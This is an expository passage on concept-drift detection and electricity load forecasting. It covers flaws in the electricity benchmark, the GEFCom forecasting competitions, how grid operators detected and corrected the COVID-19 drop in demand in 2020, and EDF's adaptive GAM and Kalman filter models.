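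Predicting that each label will repeat the previous one works so well because the labels come in long runs. About 58% of them are DOWN, so if they were independent, two in a row would match 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of the time. In the real data, the label switches only about seven times a day, so it stays the same for more than three hours on average.

Long runs of the same label also raise the score of a detector that gives alarms for no reason. Žliobaitė considers a model that ignores its inputs and predicts whichever label has been more common since its last restart. A detector restarts the model at random, with probability ρ after each record. If ρ is 0, the model never restarts and ends up always predicting DOWN, which is right 58% of the time. Accuracy rises with ρ, reaching 85% when ρ is 1 and the model restarts after every record, remembering only the latest label. That detector gives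 48 false alarms a day and would be useless to a grid operator, but it would beat most of the published methods on this benchmark.

Žliobaitė recommended that anyone who uses the data at least report the score of the repeat-the-last-label rule alongside their own. In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), Bifet, who had introduced ADWIN with Gavaldà ten years earlier, showed that a trigger that fires at regular intervals, without looking at the data, can improve a classifier when successive labels are related. This trigger beat some of the leading detectors on the electricity data and on a dataset of forest types. Bifet advised against judging detectors only by the accuracy of the classifiers that use them. He suggested instead using artificial data, where the researcher knows the date of each change, and measures such as the average time between false alarms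 and the share of changes missed. Industrial statisticians had been judging Page's CUSUM in much this way for decades.

### What later tests found

De Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts*, repeated the experiment with real classifiers, including a Hoeffding tree, which is a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and Leveraging Bagging, which combines 30 such trees and replaces the worst one whenever ADWIN raises an alarm. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, ran a similar comparison with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each input as a separate piece of evidence. The table gives percentage accuracy on the New South Wales data.

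| When the model restarts or replaces a part | Naive Bayes (Gower-Winter and colleagues) | Hoeffding tree (de Almeida and colleagues) | Leveraging Bagging (de Almeida and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 76.3 | 79.2 | – |
| When a detector raises an alarm | 82.4 (DDM) | 85.4 (DDM) | 89.8 (ADWIN) |
| At random | – | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| Every 60 records | 86.3 | – | – |
| No model, repeat the last label | 84.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 |

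With the single tree, DDM beat random restarts by about two points, even though de Almeida and colleagues gave the random trigger the best restart probability they had found. With the 30 trees, the random trigger did as well as ADWIN, so the high score came from having many trees, not from finding drift. Detectors can still help when there is a definite change to detect. On an artificial dataset whose rules change abruptly at known points, de Almeida and colleagues measured 99.6% for DDM, 94.7% for random restarts and 62.0% for repeating the last label.

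The electricity data change over time. A decision tree trained on the first tenth of the record and never updated was only 43.5% accurate on the rest, worse than always predicting DOWN. A tree that kept learning without discarding old data avoided most of that loss of accuracy. De Almeida and colleagues take this as support for an earlier finding that the drift in these data is mostly covariate shift. If so, a model needs more data from the new conditions but has little reason to discard old data.

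Frequent restarts may also work well partly because of how Harries defined the label. The label shows whether the current price is above a 24-hour average that changes every half-hour, and the public data include the current price as an input. Sixty records cover 30 hours, and a model that has seen only the last day or so of prices will have roughly the right cut-off, whatever is happening in the market.

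Gower-Winter and colleagues say that the usual inference from accuracy commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Finding drift would raise accuracy, but a rise in accuracy does not show that the detector found drift. In places, they claim more than their data support. On the electricity stream, two detectors that look only at inputs scored 86.6% and 86.7% with naive Bayes, slightly above the fixed restarts. On a stream of insect data with abrupt changes, naive Bayes reached 63.2% with ADWIN and 54.2% with a restart every 60 records. Fixed restarts are hard to beat on only some streams, and their success depends on picking a suitable interval.

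In the main tests, the best method on the electricity data was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that updated itself after every half-hour, and it scored 88.3%. In a further experiment, it could update only once every 50 records, about 25 hours, and its accuracy fell to 81.1%. Day-ahead forecasting is closer to the second condition, because forecasters must commit to tomorrow's 18:00 value before seeing today's. A benchmark that supplies the right answer within half an hour therefore overstates how well methods that depend on it, including the rule that repeats the last label, would do in day-ahead forecasting.

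Researchers still use the data, some of them more carefully. *AIBL* (2026), which tests a method that learns by storing examples, uses the first 10,000 records for setup and tuning and scores the method on the other 35,312. It reports no recovery times because the data have no marked dates of change. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) explains a broader difficulty, that a detector usually has to infer drift from a classifier's errors, so its results depend on the classifier. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, compared eight measures of detection quality with classifier performance on synthetic data and noted that the field still had no agreed way of evaluating detectors.

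### The 2012 load forecasting competition

Tao Hong, then at the software company SAS, organized the first Global Energy Forecasting Competition (GEFCom2012) with Pierre Pinson and Shu Fan. It ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. Teams had from August 31 to October 31, according to the schedule in *Global Energy Forecasting Competition* (2012). *Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012* (Hong, Pinson and Fan, 2014) reports that hundreds of people took part in its two tracks, one for load and one for wind power. The load track had 105 teams.

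The data came from a US utility with 20 zones. Teams received hourly load for each zone and hourly temperatures from 11 weather stations, from January 2004 to the end of June 2008, but not the locations of the zones or stations. The organizers had removed eight weeks from the load record, and teams had to fill them in using the actual temperatures. Teams also had to forecast load for July 1 to 7, 2008, without temperatures for those days. The organizers called filling in the missing weeks backcasting, but unlike in PJM's backcasts, teams could use load from after each missing week as well as before it.

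Kaggle ranked the entries by a weighted RMSE, in which some errors count more than others. The organizers' benchmark, a linear regression on temperature and the calendar, scored 95,588. The winners, Nathaniel Charlton and Colin Singleton of the British firm CountingLab, scored 67,214, which is 30% lower. *GEFCom2012 winners* (Hong, 2013) lists James Robert Lloyd of Cambridge second, a team led from the French utility EDF third, and Souhaib Ben Taieb and Rob Hyndman fourth, though Ben Taieb and Hyndman report in their own paper that they finished fifth.

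The winning method was also a linear regression. Charlton and Singleton (2014), in *A refined parametric model for short term load forecasting*, first modelled load as a function of temperature and its square, with coefficients that can change steadily over the years. They fitted this model separately for each zone, each hour, weekdays and weekends, and summer and winter, and the resulting 1,920 models together scored 84,362. They then added refinements one at a time and recorded the gain from each. The largest gains came from letting the response to temperature change within a season (4,359 points), smoothing the temperature forecast (3,541), correcting for recent errors (3,090) and treating public holidays separately (2,898).

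No weather forecast was available for the July week, so Charlton and Singleton used average temperatures from around the same dates in the four previous years. Averaging over 25 days on either side instead of 10 improved their score more than correcting for recent errors did, which suggests that the contest partly measured how well entrants estimated temperature. Charlton and Singleton called this part of the task somewhat artificial, because a real utility can buy a weather forecast.

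Nedellec, Cugliari and Goude (2014), in *GEFCom2012*, describe the EDF team's three-layer method. The first layer models the slow trend, and the second is a generalized additive model (GAM), a regression that adds up smooth curves for temperature, time of year and other variables. The third is a random forest trained on the first two layers' errors in the weeks around the target. In the team's own tests on 2007 data, the third layer reduced the error for the whole utility from 58,164 to 53,537 kW, or 8%. The team trained the forest on the two weeks before and two weeks after a missing week, but had only the four weeks before to use for the July forecast.

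### A zone whose load almost tripled

The 2012 data contain a clear example of a change that puts a model out of date. At the beginning of 2008, load in zone 10 jumped to about 2.8 times its previous level and stayed there until the record ended six months later. Participants on the contest's forum suggested that the utility had redrawn the zone's boundary. If so, the jump did not come from a change in how customers used electricity, but any model fitted to zone 10 before 2008 was still badly wrong from then on.

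The three teams whose papers describe the jump all dealt with it in hindsight, each in a different way. Nedellec and colleagues called it a "huge break point" and built one model for 2004 to 2007 and another for 2008. This avoided assuming that the old and new customers behave alike, but the second model had to forecast a week in July from data that ended in June.

Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2014), in *A gradient boosting approach to the Kaggle load forecasting competition*, kept the whole history. They took the logarithm of load, subtracted the difference between the averages before and after the jump from the later values, fitted their models, and added the difference back to the final forecasts. Subtracting a constant from the logarithm of load is the same as dividing load by a fixed factor, so the method assumes that the enlarged zone responds to heat and cold in the same proportions as the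 old one. This is reasonable if the new customers resemble the old ones, but wrong if, say, the new area is mostly industrial.

Charlton and Singleton made no special allowance for the jump. They corrected for recent errors by multiplying each forecast by the ratio of actual to predicted load at the same hour over the surrounding days. For a missing week they used the 14 days before and the 14 days after, and for the July forecast only the 14 days before. They also tried adding adjustments for zone 10, but none improved on this correction.

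The correction worked well in July because the jump was half a year old by then. It would have adjusted much more slowly in January. Suppose the regression still predicts the old level, set to 1, and the actual load is now 2.8. After one day at the new level, the 14-day ratio is (13 × 1 + 2.8) / 14 = 1.13, and the next forecast is 60% too low. After a week the ratio is 1.9 and the forecast is still 32% too low. The ratio reaches 2.8 only after two full weeks. A persistence forecast would have been close to right after one working day. The contest could not show this difference, because the July week was the only one that teams had to forecast from earlier load alone.

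Teams had the full record and could see the jump on a chart, so they did not need a monitor to find it. In a live system, a jump this large would set off almost any alarm on the first day, and if the boundary explanation is right, the utility would have known about it beforehand. The hard part for the operator would have been deciding how much of the old history still applied, and the three teams differed on that question.

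Cleaning data in hindsight can remove real changes in load, another problem that the competition did not reveal. Charlton and Singleton discarded every day on which any hour's load was below 20% of the zone's average, assuming that such values came from power cuts or faulty meters. That removed 158 days, 147 of them in zone 9, an industrial zone where load follows factory schedules more than temperature. They later suspected that some of the low values had been correct. The same filter in a live system would delete the first days of a long factory shutdown, when a monitor most needs the data.

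### Probabilistic forecasts in 2014 and 2017

The second competition, GEFCom2014, attracted 581 participants from 61 countries to four tracks, on load, prices, wind power and solar power. Teams had to forecast 99 percentiles for each hour instead of a single number. In the load track, they forecast a US utility's hourly load one month at a time over 15 rounds, and with each new round they received the actual load for the month they had just forecast. The data package described in Hong (2017), *GEFCom2014 load forecasting data*, has a subfolder for each round.

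The organizers scored the percentiles with the pinball loss. For percentile q (written as a fraction), forecast f and actual load y, it is

q × (y − f) if y is at least f, and (1 − q) × (f − y) if y is below f.

If the 90th percentile forecast is 110,000 MW and load is 105,000 MW, the loss is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. If load is 115,000 MW, the loss is 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500. The penalty is larger when load exceeds the forecast because that should happen only one time in ten. Averaging the loss over all percentiles and hours favors forecasts that are both accurate and well calibrated.

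An EDF team with two of the same members, Nedellec and Yannig Goude, won the load track. The team first made a probabilistic forecast of temperature, then passed temperature scenarios through a GAM adapted to predict percentiles. Forecasting temperature first suits a load forecast made weeks ahead, when the weather is the main unknown.

A probabilistic forecasting model is probably out of date if load falls below its 10th percentile far more than 10% of the time. This test works faster for forecasts that look less far ahead, because their errors are usually smaller. Suppose demand falls permanently by 3%. If a month-ahead forecast has errors with a standard deviation of 10% of load, mostly because of weather, the share of hours below the 10th percentile rises from 10% to about 16%, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of a mild month. For a day-ahead forecast with a standard deviation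 of 1.5%, the share rises to about 76%. A month-ahead contest can therefore be a good test of how teams handle uncertain weather, but it is a poor test of whether they would notice a modest change in demand.

GEFCom2017 required probabilistic forecasts across a hierarchy of areas and drew more than 300 people from over 30 countries. Its qualifying round, which began in December 2016, was the first in the series in which the period being forecast had not happened yet. Teams forecast load for the zones of ISO New England, the grid operator for six northeastern states, and for the region as a whole. Some were limited to a fixed set of data, and others could use any data. The final round returned to historical data, from a US utility.

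In the real-time round, unlike in 2012, teams could not use load from after the target period, clean up a break in hindsight or tune a model against the answers. But each forecast covered a whole calendar month that had not yet begun, so a team that was wrong on January 3 could not correct its forecast for January 4 and could at best use what it learned in a later month. The round also lasted only a few months, so it could test how teams respond to a change only if one happened in that time.

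### Data in blocks

After running their own contest in 2021, Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues (2022) pointed out this limit in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition*. They wrote that organizers of all three GEFCom competitions had released data in blocks, so teams could not use recent load as an input. One of the co-authors, Hamidreza Zareipour, had also co-written the paper on GEFCom2014.

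Teams in the 2012 competition could make some use of recent load. Ben Taieb and Hyndman used load from the previous 12 hours and the previous week as inputs, and beyond the first day of a target week they substituted their own forecasts for the missing values. Charlton and Singleton's correction used the latest 14 days. But teams could not see the result of one day's forecast before they made the next. A forecaster at a grid operator sees that result every day, and every monitor that watches forecast errors depends on it. Because the competition withheld load in blocks, it left out the part of the job in which anyone would discover that a model had gone out of date.

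In notes on the published data, Hong described the 2012 contest as closer to data mining than to forecasting and "not a realistic forecasting process", because teams could submit many times while Kaggle kept the best score. Until the end, Kaggle showed teams their score on only part of the answers. Nedellec and colleagues think they fitted their temperature forecasts too closely to this public part. Charlton and Singleton's final entry contained two changes that had looked helpful on the public part but turned out to make the score slightly worse. Hong advises researchers to ignore the Kaggle set-up and use the 4.5 years of data for forecasts that roll forward through time.

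Even so, there were good reasons for this format. Hong, Pinson and Fan wanted to bring new ideas into energy forecasting and leave a public pool of data on which researchers could compare methods, and a fixed block serves both aims. A hundred teams in different time zones can work on the same problem in their spare time, and anyone can repeat the exercise years later. Daily rounds are much more work for everyone. Farrokhabadi and colleagues had to release data, collect forecasts and score them every day, and decide what to do about teams that missed a deadline. Of the 37 teams that entered their 30-day evaluation, 20 finished. Thirty days was also too short to separate teams of similar skill, whereas a block contest can score as many weeks as the organizers withhold.

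A competition can give daily feedback using old data, as the 2021 organizers did by giving teams two-month-old load data one day at a time. Organizers could replay zone 10 in the same way, releasing the first weeks of 2008 day by day and counting the days each team took to raise an alarm and then to bring its error back to normal.

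## Spring 2020: how quickly grid operators noticed

Unlike entrants in the competitions, grid operators across Europe and North America had to discover in March 2020 that their models had gone out of date, and they had to keep issuing a forecast every day while they repaired the models. The evidence of how they managed consists mostly of committee slides, press statements and trade news, and hardly anyone recorded the day they first noticed a problem.

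### When load began to fall

Italy locked down first. *System Operations impact of Covid-19* (Carlini, Boulet and colleagues, 2020) reports that weekday demand there fell by 10 to 15% in early March, when schools closed and many people began working from home, and by another 5 to 10% right after the prime minister's lockdown announcement of March 11. *COVID-19 Impacts and Preparations* (2020), a set of slides from EPRI, a US research institute that works with electricity companies, puts the early drop at only 3 to 4% of peak demand, at a time when the government had shut down just the north. After that the two accounts roughly agree. EPRI found peaks 10 to 14% lower on the first two days of the national lockdown and 18 to 21% lower by the following Wednesday. These figures are rough because EPRI compared the peaks with earlier weeks and with 2019 without correcting for the weather.

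Degremont and Beeker (2020) noted that French demand over the first two weeks of lockdown was 15 to 20% below that of a typical March, and that weekday demand looked like demand on a public holiday. In Spain, Carlini and colleagues report that demand was 8 to 10% below the previous year's at first, 17 to 19% below while the government halted all non-essential work, and 14 to 18% below once some workers had gone back in April. A Spanish forecaster who had corrected a model for the first drop would have needed to correct it again about two weeks later.

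The drop in the United States was smaller and came later. On March 23, PJM said that from March 17 to 19 its morning and evening peaks were both about 5% lower than expected, and that the morning peak came at 9 or 10 a.m. instead of 8 (T&D World, *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day*, 2020).

Estimates differ on when the change reached PJM. Bryson (2020), speaking for PJM in *Technical Conference Regarding Impacts of COVID-19 on the Energy Industry*, told federal regulators that the effect became noticeable around mid-March and intensified around March 23, when many states' stay-at-home orders took effect. Another estimate puts the break at about March 1. It compares each hour of 2020 with the hour of most similar weather in earlier years, matched by day of the week and time of day, and finds that load was 10.6% lower than expected between March 1 and April 7.

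Mid-March is a more plausible start date than March 1, when schools and offices in PJM's region were still open. The pairing could also match a March evening with a darker one in January, when people had their lights on earlier, which would make part of the normal change from winter to spring look like an effect of the pandemic. A version that corrected for the month showed only a slight break around March 1, amid a lot of noise. PJM had already lowered its forecast for Monday, March 16, so the detection delay was about two weeks if the change began on March 1 and close to zero if it began in mid-March.

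### Four dates for five operators

The table gives the four dates for PJM, for the operators of New York (NYISO), the Midwest (MISO) and California (CAISO), and for Terna, which runs the Italian grid. A dash means the operator's public documents and the press coverage give no date.

| Operator | Change began | Someone noticed | Someone understood it | Forecast good again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Mid-March, or about March 1 | By March 16 | Broadly by March 23 | Corrections by hand from March 16, but no improvement in average error by early April; end date – |
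| NYISO | By March 16–20 | – | By April 13 | Model updates still to come on April 13; two models under comparison on June 29 |
| MISO | About March 14 | By April 3 | – | Improving by April 3, still too high on April 14; end date – |
| CAISO | March 16–20 | In March | By June 25 at the latest | Adjusted model ahead of the old one from March; end date – |
| Terna | Early March, or March 11–12 | – | – | Error possibly shrinking from March 14–15; end date – |

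Most entries in the column for noticing are bounds rather than exact dates. For example, "By April 3" for MISO is based on a headline summary in RTO Insider's *MISO Deepens Insights into Pandemic Impact* (2020), which reported that MISO's load forecasts were gradually improving. MISO's staff had presumably noticed the problem well before they began to make progress on it.

Grid operators knew the cause at once from the news, but they took longer to work out how large the effect was at each hour and in each area, and which customers were behind it. In mid-April, Blagoy Borissov, who managed forecasting at MISO, was still calling this a "cat-and-mouse game", according to Tomich's report. *Impacts of COVID-19 on NYISO Demand* (Alonge, 2020), a set of slides on New York, went further than most. It uses data up to April 6 and shows that the drop in each region was proportional to the share of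 commercial customers in its load.

No operator gave a date when its forecast had fully recovered. The Italian record comes closest to showing a quick recovery. EPRI measured a mean absolute error of 3.1% for Italy's day-ahead forecast in the week from March 11, against 2.2% in the week before and 1.9% in the same week of 2019. The forecast was worst on the Thursday and seemed to improve after the weekend. Demand was still falling then, so the improvement suggests that someone, or some automatic correction, had already begun to lower the forecast.

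PJM's record is less encouraging. Its day-ahead forecast, as of 9:45 each morning, had an average error of about 3% during the first weeks of the pandemic. By percentage error, March 2020 was its fourth-worst month since January 2014. The first week of April was on course to be worse still, although PJM had announced on March 23 that its dispatchers had greatly improved the forecast. The announcement is consistent with these errors if the dispatchers made most of their corrections after 9:45, closer to the time of use.

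### The backcast, step by step

The operators' main tool for measuring the break was the backcast. It works as follows.

1. Take a model fitted to data from before the change and stop updating it.
2. Leave recent load out of its inputs. PJM used a neural network based on temperature for its March backcast.
3. Once a day is over, enter the temperatures that the weather stations recorded, along with the day of the week and the season. The result is an estimate of what load would have been if people had behaved as before.
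4. Subtract this estimate from the actual load.
5. Compare the gap with the gaps that the same model produced in ordinary times.

Without the second step, the model would gradually adjust to the change it is supposed to measure. If half of its forecast came from last week's load, and demand fell by 10% and stayed there, the gap between forecast and actual load would halve after a week.

A backcast can serve as a monitor as well as an estimate if its errors are compared with those from ordinary times. CAISO, the California grid operator, explained in *COVID-19 Impacts to California ISO Load & Markets* (2020) that its model always makes some error, but that the errors after the closures were outside the normal range. Control charts use the same reasoning. CAISO did not publish the limits of that range or a false alarm rate, so outsiders cannot work out how small a change the method would have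 caught.

Backcasting worked well mainly because it removed the effect of weather, the most common cause of a bad forecast other than an outdated model. Itron supplies forecasting models to several of the North American operators. Its *Latest Trends in Estimated Load Impacts of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (2020) compared load from March 22 to April 6 with the average for March and April of the three previous years, without adjusting for weather. Texas load was 2.8% above this baseline because of a heatwave in the first week. Without that week, it was 1.2% below. California load was 8.5% below the baseline, while CAISO's backcast put the average weekday reduction between March 23 and June 7 at 3.7%. The two California figures cover different periods, and Itron warned that growth in solar panels had also inflated its figure.

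Errors in the weather forecast can also make a load model look out of date when it isn't. CAISO's peak forecasts were unusually poor in May 2020, and an observer might have blamed the pandemic. On May 28, one of the worst days, the coast was more than five degrees cooler than forecast and load was far lower than predicted. In a backcast, which uses the actual temperatures, that miss would not count against the load model.

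Another advantage of a frozen model is that its errors stay visible when people correct the issued forecast by hand. For March 16, PJM would normally have expected about 100,000 MW, but it lowered the forecast to about 94,500 MW. The actual load was about 95,500 MW. The issued forecast was therefore 1% too low, which is an ordinary error and the opposite of what a lockdown would cause in an outdated model. The uncorrected figure was 4.7% too high. Because dispatchers had already adjusted the issued forecast, a drift detector would have found a large error that day only if it had been run on the uncorrected one.

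The backcast can also make a large break look small if it is averaged over too long a period. On April 6 PJM posted a comparison for the whole of March that suggested only a slight difference from normal, according to Power Magazine. The first half of the month had been close to normal, and growth in household use offset some of the fall in office use.

The published percentages are also easy to misread. Seymour (2020), in *MISO Update for Michigan Public Service Commission*, compared actual energy use in the Midwest with a simulation of normal use. Actual use was below the simulated figure by 2.3% in the second half of March, 9.0% in April and 9.6% in May. Seymour's slide gives about 10.6% for May because it divides the same gap by actual use, which was lower.

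The gap between actual load and the old model's backcast can shrink even while the model is still out of date. Gledhill (2020), in *Recent COVID-19 Load Impacts*, reported that PJM's weekday peaks were only 1.9% below the backcast in July and August but 4.6% below it in October, although recent days had been better. Gledhill attributed this to people working at home, which made load more sensitive to heat. In summer their air conditioning partly made up for the empty offices, and the shortfall returned when the weather cooled. Total energy use, which depends less on the hottest hour, had hardly recovered. It was 4.1% below the backcast in the summer and 4.4% below it in October. Gledhill advised treating the estimates as "a guide not a rule".

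### Repairs by hand

The quickest fix was to lower the forecast by judgment, as PJM's dispatchers did. PJM's models had no input for social distancing, and in its March 23 statement PJM called the dispatchers' experience one of its most valuable tools.

Forecasters also tried treating a weekday as a weekend, a holiday or a snow day, when schools close and some parents work from home. This substitutes a whole daily profile that the model has already learned, so it can correct the time of the morning peak as well as the level of load. PJM and NYISO both used the snow day comparison, and RTO Insider reported that MISO's weekdays were looking more like weekends.

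However, no single familiar day stayed a good match for long, because demand kept changing as restrictions tightened. Snow days were also an imperfect comparison, since they are normally cold and over within a day or two. Rob Allerman, who ran power analytics at the forecasting company Enverus, told Tomich that there were no good analogies.

Itron recommended a more systematic repair, a new input called Endshift. It is 0 before the closures and 1 once they are fully in force, and it can rise in stages in between. If the closures begin on March 15, for example, Endshift might be 0.2 that day and 0.4 the next, reaching 1.0 on March 19. The model then estimates one extra number, the change in load when Endshift is 1. If that change is −5,000 MW, the forecast falls by 2,000 MW on a day when Endshift is 0.4.

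That number is hard to estimate from a handful of days. Suppose the model's ordinary daily errors have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW and all its other terms are already well known. After the first day, with the variable at 0.2, the estimate has a standard error of 1,000 / 0.2 = 5,000 MW, which is as large as the effect itself. The standard error falls to about 1,340 MW after three days and about 670 MW after five. During the first days, a dispatcher's guess may well be better than the regression. The estimate also depends on the forecaster's assumptions about how quickly people stopped going to work and when the restrictions will end.

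A single shift moves the forecast by the same amount at every temperature. Itron therefore advised waiting for more weeks of data and then adding terms that let the effect vary with temperature and the day of the week. During hot weather in California from May 4 to 10, CAISO found little or no reduction in the evening peak, though morning and midday load was still well down. A shift estimated on mild April evenings would have made the forecasts for those hot evenings too low.

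Some models partly corrected themselves. Allerman described one that forecast 50,000 MW for 8 a.m. When the actual load was 45,000 MW, it lowered its next forecast, and it kept adjusting each day. Aidan Tuohy of EPRI thought that such models caught up fairly quickly, but PJM's errors in early April suggest that this was optimistic while load was still changing. Researchers in France later tested models that adapt continuously, some of which used data on people's movements.

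CAISO published the clearest figures on how much a repair helped. In its June 25 slides for the *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2020), it reported that day-ahead accuracy improved over the unadjusted "base model" by 1.39% in March, 2.17% in April and 2.82% in May. CAISO did not define these percentages. They could be percentage points of MAPE, the measure in its accuracy charts, or a relative reduction in error.

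The 2.82% cut in error is much more likely to be in percentage points than relative. An old model not updated for a 3.7% fall in weekday load should have an error a few points higher. A relative cut of 2.82% in an error of 3% would be less than a tenth of a point, which is hardly enough to present on a slide. If the cut is in percentage points, the base model's day-ahead error in May was at least 2.82% and probably well above that.

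The gain was much smaller for forecasts made closer to the time of use. In April it was 0.57% for the forecast a few hours ahead, 0.26% for the hour-ahead forecast and 0.03% for real-time dispatch. A forecast made minutes ahead can start from the latest reading, which already includes the effect of empty offices, but a day-ahead forecast can't use a reading so close to the time it predicts.

New York was slower to change its production system. On April 13, Alonge listed updating the day-ahead and real-time forecasting system as a next step. On June 29, Alonge and Edelson (2020) were still plotting the production model's errors against those of a "COVID model" in *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*. They described the work as modeling the "wedge" between expected and actual load, with extra rounds of training and close attention to how load responded to the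 weather.

### Where the error hid

Averaging the error over the whole day hid much of the problem. *Impacts of statewide lockdowns on the United States power grid* (2020), from Invenia, a company that applies machine learning to electricity grids, plotted the average weekday error for each hour of the day in late March and April. In PJM, MISO and NYISO the forecasts were much too high at about 6 a.m., when load normally climbs toward the morning peak.

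If people get up later, that alone can make the morning forecast too high, even if they use as much electricity as before. In an invented example, a grid's load is normally 80,000 MW at 05:00, 85,000 at 06:00, 95,000 at 07:00 and 100,000 at 08:00. If everyone starts the day an hour later, load at 07:00 is 85,000 MW and the forecast is almost 12% too high. At 08:00 it is 5% too high, and by 09:00 the error may have vanished. The error is largest when load normally rises fastest.

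Alonge's hourly figures for New York show the same thing in real data. They give the percentage difference between actual load and simulated normal load for the weekdays from March 30 to April 3. The last row is the unweighted average of the 24 hourly figures.

| Hour | New York State | New York City | Long Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | −2.6 | −3.7 | −2.2 |
| 07:00 | −12.6 | −17.6 | −12.6 |
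| 13:00 | −5.7 | −14.0 | +1.4 |
| 18:00 | −4.2 | −11.4 | +0.2 |
| All 24 hours | −5.7 | −10.7 | −2.9 |

On Long Island, average daily load differed from the simulation by 2.9%, so a monitor that checked only the daily average would not have triggered an alarm set at 3%, PJM's target for its own forecasts. Yet load at 07:00 was 12.6% below the simulation, while load at 13:00 was slightly above it. A separate CUSUM for each hour would have detected the morning drop quickly, but it would also have raised more false alarms. The change was easier to detect in New York City, where offices make up so much of the load that the shortfall lasted all day.

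Invenia found that forecasts by the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains, were less affected until the week beginning April 20, when they became too high at every hour of the day. That was a month after the first states issued stay-at-home orders. The error seems to have come late because demand in SPP also held up until the last two weeks of April. Warm weather and air conditioning probably kept it up for a while.

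### Was noticing fast?

PJM corrected its forecast for the first Monday of widespread closures because its staff knew from the news that schools and offices were closing. They acted before load data could confirm the change, so the apparent detection delay of zero does not reflect statistical detection. PJM had activated its incident response team early in the year and tested working from home on March 13. In France, RTE set up a crisis unit in late February to protect its staff and keep the control rooms running, according to AFD's *Informations clés pour le secteur des opérateurs électriques* (2020). American operators could also follow events in Italy, and by March 20 EPRI was sharing Italian load and forecast errors with its members and planning to work out what they implied for other regions.

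A statistical alarm would probably have been slower. Suppose that errors in PJM's uncorrected daily forecast normally have a standard deviation of 2%, and that the forecast ran 4.7% too high from March 16 onward. Each day's error is then 2.35 standard deviations, and a CUSUM with the usual allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 goes off on the third day, Wednesday, March 18. That is in time to correct the day-ahead forecast for Friday, four days after the dispatchers' first correction took effect.

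None of the operators' accounts from 2020 credits a drift detector with the first notice. They mention dispatchers, backcasts, daily calls between operators and comparisons with snow days. An alarm may have gone off in some control room without anyone thinking it worth a slide, but if detectors had played an important part, the forecasters who spent that spring explaining themselves to committees would probably have mentioned it. PJM's routine monthly measure came much later. According to minutes from PJM (2020), its Operating Committee reviewed the forecast errors for March on April 16, a month after the corrections had begun. (PJM's forecasters also check their errors every day, so the committee was hardly the first to know.)

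News can also cause false alarms. A forecaster who cut SPP's forecast in late March because load was falling in other regions would have made it too low for about a month. News also gives only a rough idea of the size of a change. PJM's first correction, 5,500 MW, was a good guess at the true March 16 drop of about 4,500 MW. Guessing the change for each of the 24 hours would have been far harder, and the errors at 6 a.m. lasted for weeks after everyone knew about the lockdowns.

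The season also made forecast errors easier to tolerate. PJM's peak on March 19 was below 87,000 MW, compared with more than 151,000 MW on the hottest day of 2019, so it had plenty of spare generating capacity. March was its fourth-worst month by percentage error, but only the 23rd-worst of 76 by total megawatts missed. A break of the same size in July would have cost much more, and might have led operators to fix their models faster.

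### When demand came back

Nearly all the forecast errors that spring were overestimates, which cost money but did not endanger supply. In mid-April, MISO's J.T. Smith was already worried that a model that had adapted to low load could forecast too little once people returned to work, which might coincide with the first hot weather. Tuohy expected demand to recover more slowly than it had fallen, which would give forecasters time to adjust.

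PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Updates Pandemic Impacts to Current Load, Long-Term Forecast* reports daily peaks 11 to 15% below the backcast in the first half of May. Between mid-May and June 3, the shortfall ranged from under 1% to just over 10%. A forecaster who kept subtracting 12% from the backcast would have forecast 88 MW for every 99 MW of actual load on the day with the smallest shortfall. That is 11% too low, almost as large an error as the worst miss during Winter Storm Elliott.

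PJM could see that peaks were recovering, but not how much of the recovery came from reopened businesses and how much from air conditioners in occupied homes. Bryson thought the homes mattered more, because peaks depend more on the weather than total energy use does, and they had recovered faster. If so, load in the summer of 2020 responded to heat in a way that neither the model from 2019 nor one fitted to April would have learned. CAISO warned in June that this might happen as states reopened. By July its backcast showed little or no reduction in load overall, with some hours about 3.5% lower than expected and others 2% higher.

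Neither PJM nor CAISO reported any harm to the reliability of supply. In Great Britain, the grid operator National Grid ESO (2020) met its demand forecasting target in April, the first full month of lockdown, but missed the target for April to June as a whole. According to Current±'s *National Grid ESO fails to hit benchmarks*, its forecasting accuracy was still below expectations in August, a month that also brought extreme weather. In the meantime, National Grid ESO had changed the description of its forecasting metric to take account of COVID-19, which makes it harder to tell from the published results when, or whether, the forecasts recovered.

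## Forecasts that adapt without an alarm, 2020 to 2021

A forecaster can correct for a change without detecting it by updating the model every day, so that it follows customers' habits as they shift. Researchers at the French utility EDF tested several ways of doing this on the lockdown of spring 2020. They ran some of the models both with and without the date of the break, which gives a rough estimate of how much a correct alarm would have helped.

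### A model built from curves

EDF's main forecasting tool is a generalized additive model (GAM). Obst and colleagues write it as

y(t) = β₀ + f₁(x₁(t)) + … + f_d(x_d(t)) + ε(t)

Here y is load, each x is an input such as temperature or the time of year, and ε is random error. The curves f are splines, which are sums of overlapping humps, and fitting a curve changes only the heights of its humps. Fitting minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty on sharp bends, which keeps the temperature curve from bending to fit every unusual day in the record.

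An engineer can plot each curve and read off how much load a cold day adds. But the curves don't change until the engineer refits them, and these were last fitted to data ending in August 2019, so recent events affect the forecast only through the inputs for yesterday's and last week's load. Those inputs, along with the easing of the lockdown, probably explain why the frozen GAM's MAPE fell from 4.83% in the first month to 3.12% over the next seven and a half weeks.

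### Rescaling the curves every day

The GAM for a single half hour has dozens of coefficients, too many to re-estimate from a few days of lockdown data. Obst and colleagues therefore kept the shape of each curve and let only its size change, using ten multipliers, θ, one for the constant and one for each of the nine terms. If people heat fewer buildings, for example, the multiplier on a temperature curve can shrink.

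To track the multipliers they used the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 for following a moving quantity through noisy measurements. It rests on two equations:

y(t) = θ(t)·f(t) + ε(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(t)

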